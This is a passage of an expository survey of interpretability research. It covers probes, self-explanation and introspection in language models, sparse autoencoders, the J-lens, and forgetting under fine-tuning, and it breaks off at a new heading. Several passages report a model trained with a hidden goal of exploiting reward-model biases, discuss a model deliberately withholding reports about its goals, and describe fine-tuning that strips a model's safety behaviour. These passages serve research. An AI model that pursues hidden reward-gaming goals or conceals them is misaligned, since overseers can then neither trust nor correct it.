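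In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, using several controls. They gave it 1,200 sets of premises and asked whether a given conclusion followed from each. Half of the conclusions did, and a single edit had made the rest invalid. The model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe of the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even for forms of argument that were not in the probe's training data. Word overlap between premises and conclusion gave an AUC of only 0.76, and a separate text-reading model gave 0.64.

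Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was already in the output probabilities. The margin between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" (the first minus the second) had an AUC of 0.89 without any training. Valid conclusions tended to have larger margins, but every margin was above zero, so the model always chose "yes". Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 5 and an invalid one a margin of 3. The model accepts both, although a cut-off of 4 would separate them. Moving the cut-off raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%. In the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the margin reached 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so the probe added little.

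Comparing the probe with the margin therefore helps explain a wrong answer. If both rank the options well, the cut-off causes the error. If only the probe does, the information is in the activations but doesn't reach the output. If neither does, the activations contain nothing that a linear probe can detect. Villuri and colleagues found this last case in a task where an ant moves around a grid and the model must check the ant's final position. For long paths, the probe's AUC was 0.58 and the margin's was 0.54, both close to guessing. For short paths, they were 0.70 and 0.59, so the activations held some information that was missing from the output.

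A badly placed cut-off cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the scores, which moving a cut-off does not change. Their best external score was the probability that the model labels an answer correct, computed from its choice between two replies. This score ranks answers just as a margin would, but the probe still did better. Perhaps recalling obscure facts leaves more information unexpressed than checking an argument whose premises are all in the prompt.

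Villuri and colleagues also tried the more common design, in which a probe judges answers the model wrote itself, and that result is more of a problem for *Inside-Out*. A classifier using ten features of the visible text did as well as the probes or better. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe only with scores based on the model's own probabilities. The correct answers they added came from a database, while the wrong ones came from the model and could include invented names. A classifier that preferred real, well-formed names might separate them fairly well. That probably wouldn't explain the probe's whole advantage over the probability-based scores, but a text-only control would show how much of it remains.

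### Whether the information is specific to one model

Activations from a second model provide another control. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from a question alone, whether a particular model would answer it correctly. If Llama's activations predict Qwen's mistakes as well as Qwen's own activations do, the probe is probably detecting how hard the question is, which any model might represent.

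On the full sets of test questions, a model's own activations were not consistently better than another model's at predicting its success. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so one model's success was a good predictor of another's. When the researchers kept only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations predicted its success on factual questions about 5% better, but gave no advantage in mathematics. This makes sense if factual success depends on what each model has memorised, while the same mathematical problems are hard for most models.

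Keeping only the disagreements puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because any information in that model's activations about its own success now favors the wrong prediction. This may exaggerate the 5% gap, but it couldn't create a gap unless activations contained information specific to their own model.

*LUMOS* (2026) criticises work of this kind for rarely checking what was in the model's training data. Without that check, when a probe fails to find a fact, researchers cannot tell whether the fact was missing from the data or the model stores it in a form the probe cannot read. Tests of unlearning have the same problem, because researchers need to know that the model had learned the fact before they tried to remove it.

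### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A model that gives the right answer can still describe its method wrongly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They found that it uses two routes in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit exactly, because the model has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

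The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It said that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens, which is how schools teach addition. When the researchers traced the 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same routes as before and no sign of the school procedure. Claude's explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9, but it leaves out the estimate and adds a carrying step that the researchers didn't find.

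Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training text contains many human explanations of addition, and the model learned to produce similar ones. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until they gave the right sums, which didn't require its method to match the explanations.

*Circuit Tracing* describes the method behind this finding in detail. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for this part of the network, made up of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a sum whose last digit is 5. For a given prompt, the method produces a graph of how the active features influence one another and the output. The researchers remove the weak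 links and group similar features by hand.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers alter the matching activations in the original and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they tested the addition feature on a different task, predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to add even when the prompt is not an addition problem.

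It is less certain that the carrying step is absent. The replacement does not reproduce the original exactly, and the method puts the difference into error terms that nobody can interpret. It also copies the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without explaining them. Part of the calculation could be in the error terms or the attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even those graphs capture a small part of what the model does. Still, the model has no obvious need for a hidden carrying step, because its estimate of the sum already serves the same purpose.

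Research suggests that other models also add by methods unlike the one taught in schools. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that they add by rotating it. Rotation can give the last digit of a sum if the digits 0 to 9 are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle. Adding 6, at 216 degrees, to 9, at 324 degrees, gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, and the digit at 180 degrees is 5. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* also reports circular representations of numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, in a part of the network that handles many kinds of addition, such as counting six months on from August.

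People can therefore describe how a model does addition, which Claude 3.5 Haiku could not do when asked. Producing that description took a lot of work, even though the task is very simple. The memorised digit pairs and the rotating helix come from different models and different methods, so it is unclear whether they are two mechanisms or two descriptions of similar ones.

### Models that describe what they have learned

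Models do sometimes describe themselves accurately. In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to prefer risky options in economic choices. The training examples showed the choices but never described them as risky. When asked about its attitude to risk, the model described itself as bold. Models trained to write insecure code also tended to say that their code was insecure.

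No training example contained these descriptions, so the models were not repeating them, but the descriptions may not come from introspection either. Fine-tuning can act much like a steering vector, as the owl experiments showed. A vector that represents risk-taking could push the model towards both risky choices and the word "bold", without the model having any representation of its own behaviour. The self-description would be accurate and would change with the fine-tuning, but it would be a separate effect of the vector rather than an observation of the model's choices.

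*Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. These models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data about it. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed too. Ashuach and colleagues note, however, that the advantage over other models was often limited to simple tasks.

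### Injecting a concept and asking about it

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out stricter conditions for introspection. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would produce a different report. The model also can't have inferred the state from its own earlier words, and it should have some representation of being in that state before it reports it. If someone stimulates a model to say "love" and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", the report is accurate, but it may only reflect an urge to produce that word.

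In the experiments, first published in October 2025, Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it prepared to answer a request such as "Tell me about dust". Subtracting the average activations for other words left a vector that roughly represents dust. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, then added the vector while asking whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it noticed something before mentioning the word, and then named the concept correctly. Another language model judged the replies.

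With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. Anthropic's released models produced no claims of detecting a thought in 100 trials without an injection. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%. Choosing the best layer and strength makes the 20% figure optimistic, but that choice can't explain all of such a large difference.

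Further controls ruled out simpler explanations. To test whether the vectors made the model more likely to say "yes" to anything, Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say "yes" more often. To test whether the model claimed to detect a thought only so that it could mention the concept, Lindsey used a different prompt that invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

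A model's ability to recognise an injected concept depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept. Even successful replies often include unsupported details, such as that the thought feels intense or artificial, and these experiments cannot show whether such details correspond to anything inside the model. In one failed trial, the model denied noticing any thought after an injection of "ocean", then remarked that the ocean was calm.

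In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had also added the vector for "bread" to the activations before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations and not just on the text. But the claim of intent was false, since the model had never chosen the word. A report can depend on an internal state and still mislead if something has interfered with that state.

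### Comparing self-reports with reports from another model

Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, got a negative result with 21 open models. They tested grammar and word prediction, where a model's answers can be compared directly with its own probabilities. A model that has learned a rule of grammar should usually give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one, so the researchers could ask the model which sentence was grammatical and check its reply against those probabilities.

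A model's replies can agree with its probabilities because both are correct, so agreement alone does not show that the model has access to its own probabilities. Suppose models A and B assign nearly the same probabilities to a set of sentences. If A's replies match A's probabilities no better than they match B's, the replies show no special access to A. Song and Mahowald found no such access in the models they tested. This does not directly contradict the injection results, because the models were different, and a model might detect a strong artificial disturbance but have no access to the small differences in probability that make up its knowledge of grammar. The models in Lindsey's injection experiments also failed to detect the disturbance most of the time.

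*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions the positive results for another reason, arguing that a model's advantage in explaining itself follows from its architecture. The model processes its own activations in the form it normally uses, whereas another model must first learn to translate them. On this view, the advantage is real but is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. This seems a fair point about the word "introspection", but it matters less to someone who wants accurate reports, since an easier translation is still useful.

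### Training models to put activations into words

If models do not describe themselves well by default, training may help. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models to describe what their features represent, how their activations affect one another and which input words influence the output. The training answers came from existing interpretability methods. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could explain some new cases. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was considerably more capable.

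The main weakness is that the training answers are only as good as the methods that produced them. A model trained on incomplete accounts may learn to leave out the same things. Success after training also doesn't show that the model could have given the explanation beforehand, because the training may have created the connection between the activations and the words.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes two later methods that apply language models directly to activations. An activation oracle is a language model that receives an activation and answers questions about it. It is trained on questions about the text that produced the activation, so the researchers already know the answers. A natural language autoencoder does not need such questions for training. It consists of two models: a verbalizer that turns an activation h into an English description, and a reconstructor that predicts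 h from the description alone. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between h and the reconstruction ĥ.

Researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from h̄ and the reconstructions miss by 3, for example, the descriptions capture 70% of the variation.

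A high score shows that the description contains information about the activation, but the description can still be false. *From Correlation to Cause* reports that these descriptions make verifiably false claims about the input text, and that further training does not make such claims less frequent. A false detail may help the reconstructor if it is close to the truth. If the activation came from a story about a ferry, a description that mentions a fishing boat could still lead to a close reconstruction. The choice of words could also carry information that only the reconstructor can use, as the lists of numbers that transmitted a liking for owls suggest.

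According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), training was unstable when both parts began as exact copies of the target model, so the developers first fine-tuned them on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. A description that sounds like a sensible summary may owe some of its style to those examples. It is closer to an instrument's output than to the model's own testimony, so researchers need to check it against the input text and by altering the activations.

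### Four explanations for a wrong or missing report

A model may give a wrong report, or none, for at least four reasons. It may have no access to the information, because nothing connects the relevant activations to what it says about itself. It may have access but lack words for the information. It may produce a plausible account that it learned from human writing. Or it may be able to give the correct report but withhold it. Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change the model's internal state or the way they ask.

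| Explanation | If researchers change the internal state | If they change the question |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The report stays the same | Multiple-choice answers stay at chance |
| Access without words | Yes-or-no answers change, but descriptions remain vague or wrong | Multiple-choice answers beat chance |
| Learned story | The story stays the same even when the method changes | The story matches what people say about the same task |
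| Deliberate withholding | Suppressing the reason to withhold restores the correct report | Other instructions or incentives bring out the correct report |

The first and third explanations often go together. Claude's account of addition fits both, since lack of access would explain why the account left out the actual method, and human textbooks would explain what it described instead. A good test would be to change the model's method, for instance by swapping the features for the last digits, and then ask how it got the new answer. If its explanation still described carrying the 1, the explanation would not depend on the calculation. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers showed the same pattern when they explained their choices without mentioning position.

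It is harder to show that a model can detect something in its activations that it cannot describe, but Lindsey's experiment with random vectors hints at this. When Lindsey injected very strong random vectors, Opus 4.1 reported a thought in nine of 100 trials, but the words it named followed no clear pattern. The model seems to have detected a change and then guessed what it was. A random direction has no everyday name, so even perfect access might not produce a useful description. Undescribed structure that affects a model's reports should produce similar results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which builds on the same experiment, scores detection separately from correct identification and adds a test in which the model must name a concept. This design can distinguish a model that detects nothing from one that detects something but does not name it unprompted.

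A model that refuses to answer can also appear to lack access to its internal states. Lindsey found that some older Claude models tended to refuse questions about these states, and that versions trained to refuse less did better. Some of those versions also claimed to detect thoughts when there were none, so an increase in correct reports counts as improved access only if false alarms do not also increase. A model can learn to refuse a type of question even when it could answer, so refusals do not necessarily reflect an intention to hide something.

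A model's statement that it doesn't know something raises a similar difficulty. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default in conversations. Features for familiar people or subjects switch them off. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model didn't recognise the name and declined to answer. By altering these features, the researchers could make it answer as if it knew, or decline questions it could have answered. Its claim of ignorance therefore seems to depend partly on whether a name is familiar, and not on a search for the fact itself. Something like this might explain how Claude could recognise Stevens's prose while saying it knew nothing about him, though nobody has examined its activations in that case.

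Deliberate withholding has the least direct evidence here. The nearest case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is a model with a hidden goal. Researchers had trained it to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One supposed bias was toward recipes that contain chocolate. When asked to name the best ingredient in a soup in one word, the model answered "chocolate". When the researchers suppressed the features for these biases, it answered "vegetables" instead. They found the same features active in every conversation they examined.

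This shows that a goal can influence an answer that does not mention it. It doesn't show withholding, because the question was about soup and allowed only one word. To show withholding, researchers would need to ask the model about the goal directly and find that it reports the goal correctly under some instructions and denies it under others, with the same features active each time. They would then have to identify what produces the denial and show that suppressing it restores the correct report. This would be much harder for the thief in the diamond vault, where people don't already have the correct answer to compare with the report.

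## Estimating the learned structure that nobody has described

When a model cannot report something it has learned, people may still be able to describe it by studying the model. The broad claim about dark knowledge is that models also learn structure that they cannot report and that nobody has described. Nobody can support this claim with a current example, because any structure they described would no longer qualify.

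Past examples are easier to find. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition, for instance, was undescribed until Lindsey and colleagues traced it. Researchers have examined only a small part of what models do, so some undescribed structure almost certainly remains. It is much less clear how much there is and whether any of it can never be described. Researchers estimate the amount by measuring how much of a model's activity their descriptions capture and counting the rest as undescribed.

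### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few features, which people then try to interpret. Each feature is a fixed direction in activation space. The autoencoder has many more features than an activation has numbers, but it typically uses only dozens at a time. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to the original activation x, and the difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error.

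For example, suppose an activation is (2.2, 4.6) and the autoencoder reconstructs it using one feature, with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5. The reconstruction is (3, 4), so the error is (−0.8, 0.6). The squared length of the error is 1 and that of the activation is 26. If the mean activation is zero, the feature leaves 1/26, or about 4%, of this activation unexplained.

Larger autoencoders make smaller errors, but Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that the error seems to level off above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied what this error consists of, using existing autoencoders for three open models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B). Their "dark matter" is the variation in activations that the autoencoders don't explain, and is unrelated to Hinton's "dark knowledge".

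They tried to predict the error from the original activation with a linear map, which computes only weighted sums. If the autoencoder lacks a feature for, say, legal language, the error will contain the part of the activation that lies in the legal-language direction, and a weighted sum can recover it. Linear maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder, and between 70% and 95% of the variance in its squared length. Large and small autoencoders also made their largest errors on the same words.

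By contrast, the part of the error that a linear map could not predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers of the Gemma models as the autoencoders grew, provided they used the same number of features at a time. In other layers it shrank somewhat. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. The nonlinear autoencoder's features were also about five percentage points less interpretable, as measured by whether a language model could predict where a feature would be active from a written description alone.

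This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary features that a larger autoencoder would eventually find. It may contain structure that a sum of separate directions describes badly. Llama's circular representations of numbers are a possible example, since an autoencoder that approximates a circle with a few fixed directions will leave an error that varies with the activation's position on the circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines how autoencoders scale when features form such curves and surfaces.

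Replacing an activation with its reconstruction removes the error, which also makes the model worse at predicting text. When Engels and colleagues restored the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately, each improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part is not just noise that the model ignores. A better search for which features to use reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

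An autoencoder's reconstruction error doesn't measure how much structure remains undescribed. The autoencoder can reconstruct an activation with little error from features that nobody can label, and a list of labelled features doesn't explain how the model combines them. The error can also contain structure that another method describes well.

These measurements are from 2024, on fairly small models. The later work on Claude 3.5 Haiku reports the share of prompts for which its graphs were satisfying, not a share of variance, so it doesn't show whether the error has shrunk.

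### Finding what a model is ready to say

To estimate how much a model has learned but cannot state, researchers need to know which of its representations it can put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for these representations in Anthropic's Claude models with a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

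A language model builds up an activation at each word over many layers, and a fixed matrix W converts the last layer's activation into a logit for every token. The J-lens estimates how a small change to the activation h in an earlier layer ℓ would affect the last layer, at the same word and at all later ones. It averages this effect over about 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t.

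Here t is the position where the change occurs and t′ is the position where the researchers measure its effect. Multiplying h by J_ℓ, rescaling the result and applying W gives a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many texts matters because a vector might make "spider" more likely in one sentence by coincidence. A vector that does so across many contexts is a better candidate for a representation that the model can express.

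Each token has its own J-lens vector, and combining the whole set can produce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as all weighted sums of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights.

They then changed these representations to see whether the model uses them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" component of the activations for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such swaps changed the answer to match the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

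Another experiment tested whether the J-space has a special role in what the model reports. The researchers made concept vectors without using the J-lens, then split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it, while they replaced one part of the item's vector with the same part of a different item's vector. With the changes scaled to the same size, swapping the inside parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside parts did so in 5% of trials, and in none once the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

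This is strong evidence that these representations affect reports, and it shows that variance is a poor guide to importance. Almost all of the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* tries to reproduce a small example on an open model.

### What happens outside the J-space

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations, beyond what the same number of random vectors would capture. Much of the model's work does not depend on it. In one experiment, researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" while Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish.

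| Task | Output before the swap | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway (a French sentence had been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

The model must represent the language somewhere else to continue in Spanish. Removing the strongest J-lens vectors had similarly selective effects. Even in the heaviest version of this test, Sonnet 4.5 judged sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero.

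A model can describe some of the other 90% or more of its activity, because it can bring some information into the J-space when a question calls for it. An experiment on line lengths shows this. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks its own lines at about the right place. It has to track the number of characters to do this, but no numbers appear in the J-lens, and swapping numbers there doesn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the J-lens at 20 positions. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65.

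The method also misses some things that the model can express. Each J-lens vector stands for a single token, so "photosynthesis" appears only as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built one version for whole words and another, the oracle lens, that trains a model to write short phrases. A weighted sum of the phrases' vectors should rebuild the activation. In Haiku 4.5, the phrases captured 31% of the variance on average, after a rescaling that gives each direction more equal weight. This figure is not directly comparable with the 10%, because of the rescaling and the different model, but it shows that the estimate of what a model can express depends a lot on the method.

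People can also describe some of what lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues found sparse-autoencoder features there for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation and for the variable in a loop that counts down. In the table of who can state what, these count as things people can state, whether or not the model can.

Therefore, neither the autoencoder error nor the space outside the J-space measures structure that both people and the model fail to describe. The two sets of measurements also come from different models. A better estimate would take the autoencoder error in a single model and use interventions to test it against other human descriptions and the model's own account. The result would still depend on the methods and questions that researchers tried.

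### Whether a large network has a short description

Some researchers argue that part of what networks learn will remain undescribed however good the methods become. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a person can write the code that trains an image classifier in fewer than 100 lines and understand every line, but the trained network has millions of weights. They think a meaningful understanding of the trained network would also need a compact description, and they doubt that one exists for a network that does complicated things well.

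Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go, despite a long history of instructional books. They suggest that the rules for playing Go perfectly have a heavy tail, meaning that after someone learns any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of useful information.

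For illustration, suppose a network follows a million rules, and the importance of each is 1 divided by its rank, so the tenth rule matters a tenth as much as the first. The top 1,000 rules then account for about 52% of the total importance. The remaining 999,000 account for the other 48%, though each matters little individually.

Lillicrap and Kording attribute the problem to the amount of detail in the world that networks learn about. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song mentions red ones. No general principle yields these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. The same is true of facts about the roughly 30,000 kinds of object that people can recognise. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, but facts about balloons cannot replace facts about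 spoons.

This is a good argument that a complete account of a capable network would be very long, but it doesn't show that any particular part can't be described. Each fact about balloons fits in a sentence, and an encyclopedia can be accurate and useful even if nobody can remember all of it. The argument therefore supports only the practical claim that some structure will always be undescribed because people will never finish the list.

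How far researchers could get in describing trained networks is also less certain than it was in 2019. Lillicrap and Kording allowed then that researchers might one day find an intermediate language for these descriptions. Sparse-autoencoder features are a partial attempt at one, and language models can now draft descriptions of the features, so progress no longer depends on how fast people can write. But people still have to check the drafts and work out how millions of features interact.

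### The argument from expert systems

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a large language model's valuable capabilities are exactly those that human-readable rules cannot capture. Cheng reasons that a full explanation of a model, meaning a set of such rules that describes its behaviour on every input, would be equivalent to an expert system, the kind of program that dominated AI in the 1980s. But expert systems are weaker than language models, so the rules could not cover everything the model does.

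The weak point is the premise about expert systems. By Cheng's own account, their builders interviewed experts and turned the answers into if-then rules. The failure of those systems is therefore evidence only about the rules that experts could state and programmers could write down at the time. Researchers may extract rules from a trained model that no expert could have supplied. In the case of the retinal photographs, interviews with ophthalmologists would not have produced the differences between men's and women's eyes that researchers later found with the help of a network. And if a set of rules describes a model's behaviour on every input, as the argument assumes, it is by definition as capable as the model.

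A language model's program and weights are a trivial example of such a set. They amount to a very long list of instructions to multiply, add and compare numbers. A person can read any one of these instructions, and together they reproduce the model exactly. Cheng could fairly reply that nobody would call this list an explanation, because it is too long to understand. But the argument then depends on the claim that no shorter set of rules could match the model, which Lillicrap and Kording argue on other grounds. The history of expert systems adds little support for that claim. Cheng also cites a more relevant theorem, according to which any explanation much simpler than the model must fail on some inputs. Such an explanation could still be right about the cases people care about.

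Cheng also argues that language models cannot get around the problem by explaining themselves, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem is that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic, with axioms that a computer could list, leaves some true statements unproved. It doesn't prevent a system from describing itself completely, and many short programs print their own code. Cheng objects to using a larger model because somebody would then have to explain the larger model. That would be necessary only if people had to take its explanations on trust. They can instead test whether an explanation predicts what the smaller model does when they alter its activations.

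Even if every explanation had to leave something out, it could still cover the valuable part. For example, answering a question through an unstated intermediate step is valuable, and the experiment with the spider and the ant already explains some of how Claude does it.

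## What ordinary fine-tuning leaves in place

A model can keep structure that no longer shows in its behaviour. If a developer fine-tunes a model on legal prose and it stops writing good poetry, the training may have destroyed what the model had learned about poetry, or ordinary prompts may no longer bring it out. The difference matters for unlearning because many unlearning methods are a type of fine-tuning.

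### Losing an ability or losing the way to it

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's tendency to lose old knowledge while learning a new task. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 in a small network that learned one set of addition facts, then lost them while learning another. It happens because the same weights serve many tasks, and the new task's loss doesn't count errors on the old one. Training will therefore change any weight if doing so reduces the new loss, even if the old task depends on that weight.

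Lower accuracy on the old task doesn't show whether fine-tuning removed the information or only its connection to the usual prompt. To find out, researchers can look for the old ability inside the network, or try to restore the connection with examples that don't contain that information.

### A thin change on top of the old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked inside a fine-tuned network in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They first trained a small language model to count letters in strings, and in some versions the letter to count was almost always a. They then fine-tuned the model to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one. This shortcut correctly gives 3 for "aabbbc", but it gives 4 for "aaab", which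 has only one b.

Jain and colleagues call a small change like this a wrapper. If f is the old ability (counting a) and g is the change (adding one), the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), and f remains intact.

Some models that had learned to count a's were then fine-tuned at a low learning rate to count b's. Removing between 5 and 15 neurons let them count a's again and made them worse at counting b's. The neurons were chosen by searching for ones whose removal helped with counting a's, but deleting so few could hardly create an ability to count. A linear probe could also still read the number of a's from the activations.

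They then trained the models to count a again. Models that had practised counting b during pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while models that had hardly practised it took about 3,000. A comparison model that had originally learned to count b but not a needed about 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is not large, so the pruning and the probe are better evidence that the ability to count a had survived in the models that had hardly practised counting b.

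The researchers planted the shortcut themselves, and counting letters is very different from what language models normally do, so they ran a similar test on models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop using plot twists. One version of this training reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. They then trained both models on stories with twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories, so a single comparison could easily be off by ten points or more. But all six fine-tuned models used twists more often than the control after 30 steps.

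### Recovering facts without retraining on them

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tried to restore the connection. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a place of work. They trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 of these people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people.

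Within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps on the new people, the model's accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in training, fine-tuned each copy on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, so a copy that had lost the facts about the second half could not have relearned them this way. Yet the copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100% accuracy, and the final copy to 96%.

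This is the clearest evidence that forgetting can be mostly a loss of access, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting. They invented the facts and started from an untrained model, so the recovered answers must have come from the earlier training. They counted a recovered answer as correct only if all of it was right, but measured the drop to 10% on the first token alone, so the comparison probably understates the recovery.

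Their explanation is geometric. Suppose a layer turns an input x into Wx, and fine-tuning adds ΔW to its weights such that WᵀΔW = 0. The output then shifts by ΔWx, which is at right angles to the original output, because

(Wx)ᵀ(ΔWx) = xᵀ(WᵀΔW)x = 0.

For example, the output might change from (3, 0) to (3, 3). The first number still carries the information. But if the next layer adds the two numbers, it gets 6 instead of 3, and the model gives a wrong answer. Retraining that layer to ignore the second number would restore the old result.

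This analysis applies to simplified linear layers. In the trained model, changes close to right angles occurred mainly in the lowest layers. Freezing those layers while the model learned about the new people raised its final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%. Keeping 20% of the old questions in the training data instead raised it to 77%.

In a more practical example from Zheng and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then brought the score back to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence than the biographies, because refusing is a simple behaviour and ten examples might be enough to teach it to a model that had never had any safety training. The experiment needed such a model as a control.

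### Why a model might drift back towards its pretraining

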